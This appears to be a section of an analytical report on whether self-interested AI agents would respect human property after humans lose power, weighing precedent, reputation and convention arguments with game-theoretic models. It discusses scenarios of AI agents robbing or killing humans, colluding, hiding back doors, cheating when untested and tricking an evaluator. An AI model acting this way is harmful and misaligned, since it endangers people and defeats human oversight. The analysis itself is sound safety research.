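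Assadi's argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, is supposed to hold even when humans have no labour worth buying.

### What the argument requires

The fear of being next deters an agent only to the extent that robbing humans raises its own risk of being robbed. Suppose each agent owns 100 and would gain 5 if all the agents joined in taking what humans own. Joining in is worthwhile unless it raises the agent's chance of later losing its own 100 by more than 5 percentage points. If the agent expects to become obsolete so far in the future that it discounts the loss by half, the threshold rises to 10 points. Without that discount, if humans own so little that each agent's share would be only 0.1, a rise in risk of just over 0.1 points is enough to deter it. The precedent argument therefore becomes stronger as agents grow richer relative to humans, while the signalling argument becomes weaker,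 because agents then give up so little by sparing humans that even exploitative ones do it.

But this calculation treats the agents as if they decided together. Suppose 1,000 agents each own 100, and A's theft of the solar farm, worth 10 to A, raises every agent's risk of losing everything by 0.05 percentage points. Each agent's expected loss is 0.05, and together they lose 50, five times what A gains. But A itself loses only 0.05, so it takes the farm. No other agent loses enough to make fighting A worthwhile. Even if all the agents want the rule kept, each may therefore break it, or let others break it, unless they have already organised to enforce it.

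Having many agents also makes it more likely that one will seize human property. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that one seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. If 100 such agents decided independently, there would be a 39% chance of at least one seizure. Assadi concedes that this is somewhat concerning, but replies that the agents might police one another, since a seizure would undermine a system they all use.

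Agents can police only the seizures they can detect, and a theft that nobody discovers sets no precedent. Barnett claims that a well-designed legal system would give most AIs no compelling reason to harm humans. In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, one critic imagines an AI that stands to double its wealth if certain humans die, secretly starts a pandemic, and accepts a 40% chance of being caught. The critic thinks that human societies get by with modest enforcement because most people want to fit in and seldom look for ways to cheat, and that AIs may not share this trait.

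The agents must also own something, because an agent with no property has nothing to fear from a precedent for theft. This is why Assadi wants to give property rights to AIs that have lasting goals. Today's AI systems don't own property in this sense, so their behaviour can't show whether the fear of being next would restrain them.

The argument only works if no single agent is strong enough to do without the others, because an AI that could do everything itself would have no reason to care whether it frightened anyone. Assadi thinks such an AI could arise from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In his essay, last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of this at only 5 to 10%, because past progress has also depended on more chips and more data. He estimates the overall risk of extinction or enslavement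 at 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He offers these figures as rough guesses. He also works for a company that sells to AI laboratories, so he has a professional interest in conclusions of this kind.

The precedent argument also requires that the agents not be too good at coordinating. If they could act as one, they could rob the humans and guarantee one another's safety in the same agreement. Assadi thinks even rational agents would find this difficult, because they hide information from one another and can't always bind their future selves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. His case would weaken if agents learned to inspect one another's minds reliably.

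Finally, the argument works only if the agents expect to become obsolete, or depend on others who do. Assadi suggests that AIs might avoid this through continual upgrades, and asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answers that designers can build AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas evolution did not build human brains that way. If he is right, agents might have less to fear from obsolescence than humans do, and so less reason to sympathise with humans.

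### Where the line could fall

American slavery is a counterexample that critics of the precedent argument have raised in online debate. White Americans enslaved Black people from colonial times until the 1860s, while courts protected property and contracts among whites. Slaveholders did not fear being enslaved next. Because race was a visible boundary and they had the force to maintain it, they could take everything from one group without turning on one another.

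Assadi's point about obsolescence does not answer this objection. It gives agents that expect to become obsolete a reason to oppose a rule that protects only the useful, because they would eventually lose its protection. But a rule that protected only AIs would resemble one that protected only whites, because no one it covered could later fall outside it. An obsolete AI is still an AI, so an agent that feared being robbed in old age could support a rule that protected all AIs, however useless, and no humans.

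It would have reason to object only if it doubted that the line would stay where it was. Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose words about how "they came" for one group after another are the model for the argument. Niemöller had supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews until the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The persecution spread beyond the limits he had assumed, whereas slavery mostly stayed within its limits for generations. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains the difference. If an obvious boundary separates a victim group from everyone else, and no other boundary is as clear, robbing that group looks like a special case and people don't expect it to happen again.

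Assadi answers that AIs and humans may not be the obvious sides in a conflict. Most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and he sees no reason why AIs should unite against humans rather than form coalitions with humans or against other AIs. Europeans have fought wars against neighbours much like themselves, with allies from the other side of the world. He also expects AIs and humans to work in the same organisations for a long time before human labour loses its value. By then, he thinks, they will share a property system in which very unequal parties are safe, as Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach are today. But the ice cream seller is protected from Amazon by the same courts, police and vote as everyone else. His safety shows that a shared legal system can protect the weak while someone stronger enforces it, but not that the strong would keep enforcing it for the sake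 of the precedent.

Filan suggests testing the argument by looking at how people treat animals. People who expect AIs to overtake them have reason to treat animals well, to avoid setting an example of the strong using the weak as they please. Yet most people eat meat, and he guesses that even most people who work on AI risk do. Assadi replies that animals don't respect any such rule, since they kill one another and sometimes humans. He also says most people have never thought about the example they set for AIs, whereas every AI will know that others will succeed it. That is a fair difference. Assadi also says he may reconsider being a vegetarian. But the argument seems to have little effect on people who know it well, perhaps because none of them expects their own diet to affect how AIs behave. An agent deciding whether to rob one solar farm could likewise reason that a single robbery won't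 affect how later AIs behave.

### Conquests and broken treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that history counts against the precedent view, since humans have not respected the property even of humans from other cultures. Assadi thinks history shows that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He cites a story that the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead.

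In each of these cases, the conquerors spared the conquered because they were useful. Local rulers made a country easier to govern, and farmers paid taxes. There is no sign that any conqueror worried about the example he might set. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how the strong treat people who cannot repay or retaliate.

The treatment of Native Americans is a harder case for Assadi, who argues that it was a mistake even in terms of self-interest. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to give up hunting and older kinds of farming for modern agriculture. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could acquire the rest through sales that Assadi calls semi-coerced. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke treaties with the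 Cherokees and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames Jackson's racism and a government too weak to keep the settlers out. He says that other Native nations stopped trusting American offers as a result, which made the later wars worse.

If he is right, the breach did carry over, but only to other Native nations, who had good reason to think they were next. It did not make white Americans fear for their own farms. With nobody enforcing the rule, each settler gained land at once while others bore much of the burden of the wars. Even the policy Assadi considers economically rational, though he doesn't call it just, would have taken about nine tenths of the land. On this reading, the precedent argument might save the woman with the solar farm from losing everything, but not from a forced sale at a low price.

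Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to explain as a mistake. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and by his account its small population had lost many of its technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800, though he notes that the sources are thin and some of this is disputed. He says there was no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. Colonists killed many Tasmanians, and the authorities moved the few survivors to an island settlement, where most of them died. He argues that AIs and humans would be different because the gap in ability between colonists and Tasmanians was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a property system.

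But the gap between humans and AIs in the hard case could be at least as large, as Filan points out. Assadi accepts this, so his answer depends on whether the shared property system has lasted long enough by then to survive the gap. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, farms like those of their neighbours and a similar government, and still lost their land. Assadi would say that Jackson acted irrationally. If so, the precedent argument predicts what rational agents would do, and is less useful for predicting how the agents humans may actually face would behave.

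None of the losses that Assadi describes was a loss of credit with equals. In the 1840s, a few years after the Cherokee removal, American states agreed to repay their foreign creditors, even though those creditors could no longer sue in federal court. The economist William English attributes this to the states' concern for their reputations, as summarised in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002). So some American governments were protecting their reputations with foreign lenders soon after others had broken faith with the Cherokees, which suggests that lenders treated the two matters separately. This is not a proper test, because the states owed the debts and the federal government had signed the treaties. A better test would compare what each paid to borrow before and after the removal.

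### When a breach carries over

A reputation is general if it carries over from one kind of partner to others, and partial if it doesn't. The economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe drew this distinction to explain why governments repay foreign debts. A government that defaults but can still save abroad at market rates may never need to borrow again, because it can save the money it would have repaid and draw on it in bad years. The threat of losing its credit may therefore not be enough to make it repay. It has a much stronger reason to repay if default also destroys trust in relationships it can't replace, such as those with its own workers. Likewise, A could do without the solar farm's owner forever once it had robbed her, so the theft would hurt A only if its reputation carried over to other kinds of partner.

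Many scholars of international law have assumed that a state has a single general reputation, so breaking any treaty makes it a less attractive partner in every other. Downs and Jones argue that this is mostly wrong. States keep some agreements much more reliably than others, and their partners would be foolish to ignore this. A breach should lower trust only in agreements that involve similar burdens and that the offender values no more than the one it broke.

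Their example is a teenager who claims to be an expert but fails to build you a website. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you might decide he is untrustworthy and not ask him to look after your house. If he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks.

The condition about value matters most when one party is powerless. Suppose A's arrangement with the woman is worth 1 to A and its contract with B is worth 30. A breaks an arrangement whenever the burden of keeping it exceeds its value, and that burden is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 40. A will then break its arrangement with the woman 97.5% of the time and its contract with B 25% of the time. If the same burden affects both arrangements, learning that A has robbed her raises the chance that it will cheat B only from 25% to about 26%, while learning that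 A has cheated B makes it certain that A will also rob her. Since a powerless party is worth less to A than any other, B learns least from a breach against her. Downs and Jones similarly conclude that reputation in matters such as trade protects powerful states most and small states least.

They make an exception for new states, which have no record and must prove themselves in minor agreements before others trust them with important ones. AI agents without a record would be in the same position, so their treatment of humans might count for more. This effect would fade as each agent built a history with its peers, unless new agents kept replacing old ones.

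A refusal to trade can be a form of pressure, even if it looks like a loss of reputation. Countries imposed sanctions on South Africa under apartheid to change its conduct, not because they expected it to default on its loans. B could likewise refuse to trade with A to change how A treats humans, even if it had no doubt that A would deliver. But B would do this only if it already wanted humans protected.

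Whether A has broken a promise also matters. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster distinguishes a state's reputation for keeping its obligations from its reputation as a good global citizen. A state may honour every treaty it signs and still look like a poor citizen because it refuses to join other treaties. An AI agent that had never accepted any obligation to humans could rob them and still have a perfect record of honouring its agreements.

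The precedent argument is therefore strongest when humans and AI agents live under one set of property rules. If A's theft from humans breaks the same rules that protect B's machines, A has breached an agreement that every agent values highly, and B has reason to worry. If agents have separate rules for humans, the theft breaks only an arrangement that was worth almost nothing to A, and B can ignore it. The argument thus depends on Hanson's condition that robots use the same law among themselves as with humans, and the fear of being next does not by itself ensure that agents will meet that condition.

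## The exclusion argument: why reputation might stop at parties without power

AI agents' fear of being the next victim protects humans only if the agents apply the same rules to humans as to one another. On the exclusion view, they have no reason to. Agents could keep their promises to one another, defend one another's property and shun cheats, and still take what they liked from humans without damaging their reputations.

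### What reciprocity is worth

Hendrycks reasons that a rational agent helps others for the sake of reciprocity only if it expects to get back more than it gives. It need not calculate this each time, since selective helping can also be a habit, an instinct or a custom, but such helping benefits the agent only while the other side has something to give. He argues that AIs of roughly human ability might gain from working with humans, while AIs far beyond it would gain little. Similarly, people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, with which they have no strong reciprocal relationship. Because AIs would have plenty to offer each other, he expects reciprocity among them, with humans "left out in the cold".

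He doesn't expect other sources of altruism to fill the gap. Animals often help relatives, who share many of their genes, but humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. Groups whose members help each other can also outcompete less cooperative groups, but a group of AIs that supported humans would do worse than one that didn't, unless the humans contributed something.

This is convincing for direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity is harder for Hendrycks to dismiss, because third parties provide the reward, whether or not the one who was helped can repay. People would treat ravens well if nobody would deal with a person who harmed one. Humans can't get good treatment in exchange if they have nothing to offer, but the exclusion view also needs a claim about observers to explain why an agent's peers wouldn't reward that treatment.

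### The hen and her eggs

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could respect the property of AIs and not that of humans "without any tension or contradiction". Other AIs would see nothing wrong with it, they argue, just as you wouldn't conclude that a man was a thief if you saw him take eggs from a hen in his barn. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiated a trade. The AIs wouldn't need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, and each would do better if they didn't.

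According to the signalling argument, taking eggs from hens is almost no evidence about a person's honesty, because honest and dishonest people do it about equally often. If only thieves kept hens, taking eggs would be strong evidence of dishonesty. A man who tortured his hen would worry his neighbours, because most honest people don't do that. So the comparison with hens works only if robbing humans would be as ordinary among trustworthy AI agents as taking eggs is among honest people.

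It also assumes that the hen owns nothing. The man is in his own barn and legally owns the eggs. If he took them from a neighbour's barn, we would call him a thief. The woman with the solar farm is more like the neighbour than the hen, since the grid's records list her as an owner and agents may have bought power from her for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such titles don't last. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board marked with options. They can't say when or how the arrangement would end, but they predict that the humans in the city would soon hold almost all the power. But people could take over the city without fearing for their own houses, because nobody confuses a person with a mouse. According to the precedent argument, AI agents would have reason to fear, so the analogy counts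 against that argument only if the line between agents and humans is equally sharp.

### How reputation fails the powerless

Reputation can fail a powerless party in four ways, and observers can repair some of them.

Helping her brings the helper nothing in return. Observers can make up for this through indirect reciprocity.

A can harm the woman without facing retaliation. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to the last round of a repeated game. If two players know they'll meet exactly ten times, each can safely cheat in the tenth round, because there is no eleventh in which the other could retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares see the broken treaties with Native Americans as such last rounds. For A, every dealing with the woman is a last round. Observers, who don't share her weakness, can add another round by refusing to deal with A afterwards. But an observer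 who refuses loses a partner, so each would rather leave it to others.

A powerless victim may be unable to report the harm. A cheated agent can publish the evidence, but a powerless victim may be dead or have no access to the records, and if a whole group is killed, nobody is left to complain on their behalf. Observers can partly solve this by keeping records that don't depend on victims, as the grid does. That fails where A controls the records or nobody reads them. It also leaves agents an incentive to kill their victims rather than only rob them, because killing leaves fewer witnesses.

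Observers may also fail to count her as a party at all. In that case, B can read a complete account of what A did and see it as no different from mining ore or collecting sunlight. Hendrycks remarks that when people try John Rawls's exercise of designing a just society without knowing what place they would have in it, they rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows. Better records and stiffer penalties would not help, because the failure is in the observer's judgement. B's behaviour could change only if other observers who do count her refused to deal with B as well as A, and had enough influence for their refusal to matter.

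### The arithmetic of discriminating agents

An observer that notices harm to humans may still accept the agents that commit it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 agents are trustworthy towards peers, but only 30% of these treat humans well. The other 70% are discriminating agents, which are trustworthy towards peers but not humans. The remaining 300 agents are exploitative, and 10% of them treat humans well.

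Of the 760 agents that harm humans, 490 are trustworthy and 270 are exploitative, so an agent seen harming humans has about a 0.64 chance of being trustworthy, compared with 0.70 for an agent the observer knows nothing about. If a good partner is worth +1 and a bad one −1, the observer still gains 0.29 on average by accepting an agent that harms humans. An agent that treats humans well has about a 0.88 chance of being trustworthy, but the observer would have accepted it anyway. Harming humans therefore doesn't reduce an agent's chance of being accepted.

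The result depends on how common discriminating agents are among the trustworthy ones:

| Share of trustworthy agents that treat humans well | Chance that an agent seen harming humans is trustworthy | Observer's expected gain from accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| 61% | 0.50 | about 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | +0.13 |
| 30% | 0.64 | +0.29 |
| 10% | 0.70 | +0.40 |

With these figures, harming humans gets an agent excluded only while more than about 61% of trustworthy agents treat humans well. Below that share, agents that spared humans only to protect their reputations can stop sparing them, which makes discriminating agents even more common.

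But the result also depends on the stakes, and the observer needs evidence of character most when it makes large advance payments. Once the loss from a bad partner exceeds about 1.8 times the gain from a good one, the observer does better to turn away agents that have harmed humans, even if 70% of trustworthy agents harm them. Suppose B pays A 40 in advance for computing capacity that is worth 60 to B. B gains 20 if A delivers and loses 40 if it doesn't. On average, B loses 1.3 with an agent that has robbed humans and gains 12.5 with one that has treated them well.

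Observers also choose among candidates. If B needs one supplier and has offers from an agent that treats humans well and an agent that doesn't, it expects 0.75 from the first and 0.29 from the second. The second can still win the contract, but only by offering a discount, which comes to about 9 if B stands to gain or lose 20. That is slightly less than the 10 that A makes by taking the farm's output, so A would still rob the woman if it had to give the discount on one contract, but not if it had to give it on two. The discount shrinks if B has good evidence of how the candidates treat their peers.

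The exclusion view therefore needs a reason to expect many discriminating agents. One is that competition favours such agents. Another comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that AI training would hit on the same shortcut that natural selection took with human honour. In their account, keeping promises only when their reputations were at stake would have served our ancestors' genes best, but that distinction was too fine for natural selection to build in, and a general distaste for lying and cheating was easier. They add that even among humans, not every culture extends promise-keeping to strangers.

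They allow that weaker AIs may keep their promises to humans, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to fail in much more capable systems. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, calls natural selection a weak analogy for training because developers can shape an AI deliberately. It compares training to animal breeding instead, and argues that if people had bred humans for friendliness, they would probably have got friendly humans, at least within the present range of human behaviour. On this account, developers could make agents that are honest with everyone, but such agents might not survive competition with discriminating ones. Nobody knows the true share, and the 30% in the example is only an assumption.

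### Reading code instead of records

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument would apply even if most trustworthy agents were kind to humans. B looks at A's record because it can't see A's type. They write that agents able to inspect one another's minds wouldn't have to guess whether a partner was going to steal from them.

Game theorists have studied an extreme version of this, in which each player can read the other's source code. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, both defect and get 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game in 2004. His players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each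 program reads the other before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. Neither can gain by switching, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. But two CliqueBots whose code differs by a single character defect against each other.

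Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates.

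The FairBots meet once and have no records, reputations or fear of reprisal. They need not be written in the same programming language. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed size, and two copies of it still cooperate if that size is large enough. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), such results are hard to foresee, since some designs that look certain to defect against each other actually cooperate.

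Similar agents might even cooperate without reading any code, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This is only weak evidence about how rivals would behave, because the agents shared a goal.

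### What inspection would show about a discriminating agent

Suppose B could read A's code and found that A would certainly honour its contract with B but would take the solar farm's output. The theft would no longer be evidence of anything B wanted to know.

Barasz, Yudkowsky and colleagues built a program that behaves very much like this. PrudentBot cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns less as a result. Over ten encounters, one with CooperateBot and nine with peers, FairBot earns 20 and PrudentBot earns 21. FairBot can detect that PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, but still cooperates with PrudentBot.

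Barasz and colleagues defend this treatment of CooperateBot with an example they call facetious. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. In that sense it is cooperating with you, but nobody thinks you should infect your friends in return.

PrudentBot considers how a program treats third parties, but it gives no credit for kindness. It checks that the program would refuse to cooperate with a defector, so a program that cooperated with everyone would fail. JustBot cooperates with any program that can be proved to cooperate with FairBot, so it judges programs only by how they treat another program. If a human took FairBot's place, JustBot would be the kind of observer that proponents of the character-signal view hope for. But a program that cooperated only with FairBot would exploit JustBot,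 just as an agent that was kind only to humans would exploit an observer that considered nothing else. Barasz and colleagues don't expect JustBot to arise naturally.

Inspection could also show B why A harms humans. A might take from anyone who can't retaliate, or it might take from humans and never from AI agents. Either rule would lead A to steal from the woman. Only the first threatens B, which might one day be too weak to retaliate but will never be human. An observer that could read the rule would avoid an agent that followed the first and accept one that followed the second. Inspection would then encourage agents to target humans specifically rather than the weak in general, because that rule threatens their peers least.

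### Whether agents could read one another

Today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino doubts that anyone could feasibly prove things about such "source code". A commenter doubts that superintelligent systems would still be built this way.

Humans can't read these networks well. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* answers no. It says that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told governments that recent advances had solved the problem, and that researchers at leading AI companies who study the insides of models rejected the claim. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about how much such research could achieve, but agrees that the problem looks hard. The 2026 theory doesn't solve this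 problem. Duclaux and colleagues prove their theorems about small programs, and they assume that an agent normally has only partial knowledge of the other side. For instance, it may be able to question another agent but not see its weights.

An AI isn't necessarily a better judge, even of itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that AIs able to improve themselves will probably avoid it, because they will fear more capable systems that they don't know how to align (give the goals they intend). An AI that can't be sure what its own improved version would do can hardly vouch for it to others. The paper allows that some AIs might solve the alignment problem before improving themselves.

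B would also need to know that A runs the code it shows. In the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, one commenter suggests auditing A's logs against the code. That could show that A runs the agreed program, but not that A runs nothing else. To rule out other programs, if A has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program uses 60, B could make A use the other 40 to solve puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Another commenter answers that A might secretly have faster methods than B supposes, and argues that whatever makes it hard for humans to align AIs also makes it hard for AIs to trust each other. Others prefer to have both agents supervise the building of a third on neutral ground, which Yudkowsky and Soares also propose, but the two agents would still have to understand what they had built.

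Partial inspection helps only if it can catch cheating. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if it could always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but makes any move the player likes. If both players can do this and neither picks its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means both defect. Their example is an agent that behaves well on every test input and cheats whenever it can tell it is not being tested. In their simulations, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other.

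The theorem applies to the character signal too. Suppose B can see only how A treats humans. If A could be replaced by an agent that treated humans just as well but cheated B, what B knows gives B no leverage over A in a single deal. The signal works only if such agents are rare or hard to make.

Opaque agents could also delegate a deal to a short program that both sides can read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models play games by submitting such programs. The models learned to parse each other's code, and populations of them settled into approximate program equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate readers of another agent's strategy, because exact proofs are difficult in practice. But a readable program can guarantee only what it controls. It could release B's payment when the computing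 capacity arrives, but it couldn't stop A from switching off the machines a month later.

There could be a period in which humans have lost their power but agents still can't inspect one another. During that time, an agent's treatment of humans could be useful evidence of its trustworthiness, but it would become less useful as inspection improved. Nobody knows how long the period would last.

### Humans can talk, and hens can't

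An obvious reply to the hen example is that humans, unlike hens, can make agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this matters morally. They think people owe fair dealing to anything that can talk to them or adapt its strategy to theirs, including AIs and aliens, whether or not it is conscious, but they don't expect a superintelligence to share that view. Barasz and colleagues similarly concede that if a cold virus could predict what its host would do, and mutated accordingly, "one might well negotiate with the virus", and they say this applies far better to humans.

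But a party can negotiate only if it has something to offer or threaten. The woman can threaten to stop selling A power if it takes any without paying, but this has no effect because A needs neither her power nor her consent to take it. A virus that could predict its host would be worth negotiating with because it could also make its host sicker.

But humans, unlike hens, can speak. They can report what happened to them, which partly solves the problem of missing witnesses, and they can receive promises. If A promised to leave the farm alone and then took its output, A would be breaking a promise as well as stealing. Since B is also relying on a promise, this is some evidence against A, though B may reason that A keeps the promises that matter to A.

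Agents might also deal honestly with anyone who can make an agreement, which would include humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be honest only with those who can tell whether an agreement will be kept. They compare such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else. Humans are the gullible customers, because they can't examine an AI and work out how it will behave once it is more powerful. An AI could offer them tools for checking, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

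The woman could try to hire an AI agent to inspect A for her, as a customer who knows nothing about cars can hire a mechanic. If she had several rival agents to choose from, she could also ask for a second opinion. But she couldn't check their work either, and she would have to pay them with money that other agents could take from her.

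## The convention view: it depends on what the agents' shared norm counts

The exclusion view assumes that agents would give standing only to parties that can repay or retaliate. On the convention view, they could just as well settle on an assessment norm that lowers A's standing for robbing the solar farm. Either norm could last once most agents followed it.

David Hume discussed a version of the hard case in his second *Enquiry* (1751), with humans as the powerful party instead of the powerless one. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that justice would not restrain us and the creatures could own nothing.

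Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, reads Hume as uncomfortable with this implication. Hume wrote that Europeans had been "tempted to imagine" that the native peoples of America were creatures of this kind, and had treated them without justice or even humanity. He plainly thought the Europeans were wrong, but didn't explain what made their conduct unjust as well as inhumane.

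The passage is a problem for theories of justice as mutual advantage. In these theories, the rules of justice are those that self-interested people accept because each gains when everyone follows them. Someone who can never contribute seems to have no claim to anything, which would exclude infants and people with severe lifelong disabilities. Philosophers call this the Vulnerability Objection, and it is a large part of why these theories remain unpopular. A few philosophers, such as David Gauthier, accepted the conclusion.

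Andreou (2017) argues in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice* that rules of restraint can benefit both sides even when their power is very unequal. This argument applies to a weak party that still has something to offer, but not to a powerless one, which has nothing.

The objection matters here mainly as a prediction. If agents keep only the rules that benefit all of them, they may have no rule that protects humans. It matters less as a moral complaint, because this report doesn't ask whether AI agents would be just.

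### The Provider-Recipient game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf thinks the objection rests on an assumption the theory doesn't need. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) calls it the Contribution Requirement, under which only those who contribute to the gains from cooperation are owed a share of them. He drops it and offers a game to show that self-interested people could still share with those who never contribute. He returns to the game in his 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. The description below follows Eriksson (2022), *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, a critical study of the book.

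The members of a society meet in pairs, with new partners each round and no known last round. Chance decides whether a member is a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient in a given round. The provider produces a good and decides how much to offer its partner. An active recipient can accept the offer or reject it, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can only take what it is given, so the provider could keep everything.

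Sharing raises everyone's average payoff only if half a good is worth more than half as much as a whole one. If payoffs were proportional to shares, sharing would only move goods between members. Suppose instead that a member's payoff is the square root of its share, so that a whole good is worth 1 and half a good about 0.71. Take a member that is inactive in a fraction p of rounds, provides in all the others, and is always paired with an inactive recipient when it provides. If everyone shares equally, it gets 0.71 every round. If providers keep everything when they meet inactive recipients, it gets 1 when it provides and nothing when it is inactive, or 1 − p on average. It therefore prefers equal sharing once p exceeds about 0.29. Vanderschraaf gives the threshold for such a member as 0.2929.

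Even a member that benefits from the practice has an incentive to break it whenever its own partner is inactive. Vanderschraaf's strategy deals with this by sorting members into innocent and guilty. A member becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent partner. Providers offer half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and reject all offers from guilty ones. A provider that gives nothing to an inactive partner gains half a good once. Afterwards it receives nothing as a recipient, and it loses the goods it produces whenever its partner is active.

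This can be an equilibrium even though some recipients never contribute, because the provider's reward for sharing comes from other members. A member that is always inactive never makes an unfair offer, so it is always innocent and everyone else must share with it. But a guilty provider can keep everything when its partner is inactive, so the punishment weakens as inactive members become more common.

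### A simplified version

The same reasoning works when recipients cannot reject offers. Suppose each round an agent gives up c to help a peer and h to treat a human well, where h might be the output of a solar farm it refrains from building. While the agent is in good standing, its peers give it help worth b. If it fails in either duty, it permanently loses its standing and its peers stop helping it. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now, because it is impatient or may not be around to receive it.

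An agent that always does its duty earns b − c − h every round, for a total of (b − c − h)/(1 − d). An agent that stops doing both still receives b in that round, because its peers find out only afterwards, and then gets nothing. Its total is b. Doing its duty is at least as good when b − c − h ≥ b(1 − d), which simplifies to

h + c ≤ db.

Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and d = 0.9. Then db = 4.5, and h can be as high as 3.5. If h is 2, an agent that treats humans well earns 2 a round and 20 in total, while one that stops earns 5 in total. If h is 3.5, an agent that treats humans well earns 0.5 a round and 5 in total, so it would earn the same by stopping.

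The condition depends heavily on d. If d is 0.6, h can be at most 2, and if d is 0.3, at most 0.5. An agent that expects its owner to replace it soon has little reason to protect its standing. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, points out that this kind of cooperation breaks down altogether if the agents know exactly when their dealings will end. Agents that expect cheating in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

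The condition doesn't refer to the human, so it doesn't matter whether she could repay or retaliate, as the convention view requires. It also doesn't matter whether she benefits, so a norm that required each agent to spend 3.5 a round on harming humans would be exactly as stable. Eriksson argues more generally that the right system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour among self-interested agents.

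### The norm that ignores humans

Now suppose that an agent loses its standing only by failing a peer. Agents will help each other as long as c is at most db, which holds here because 1 is well below 4.5. Each earns 4 a round, or 40 in total. An agent that also treated humans well would lose 2 a round and get nothing back, because its peers would take no notice. It would earn 20 in total, so this norm is stable too.

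| | Total for an agent that treats humans well | Total for an agent that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The other agents count the treatment of humans | 20 | 5 |
| The other agents ignore it | 20 | 40 |

The two populations could contain equally intelligent and equally selfish agents with the same resources, differing only in what each agent expects the others to do. Basu describes conventions as creating such expectations when a game has many equilibria. He also warns that economists call an outcome "optimal" if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so a society that mercilessly exploits one group can be optimal. Both norms here could be optimal in that sense, because moving from the first to the second benefits every agent but harms the humans.

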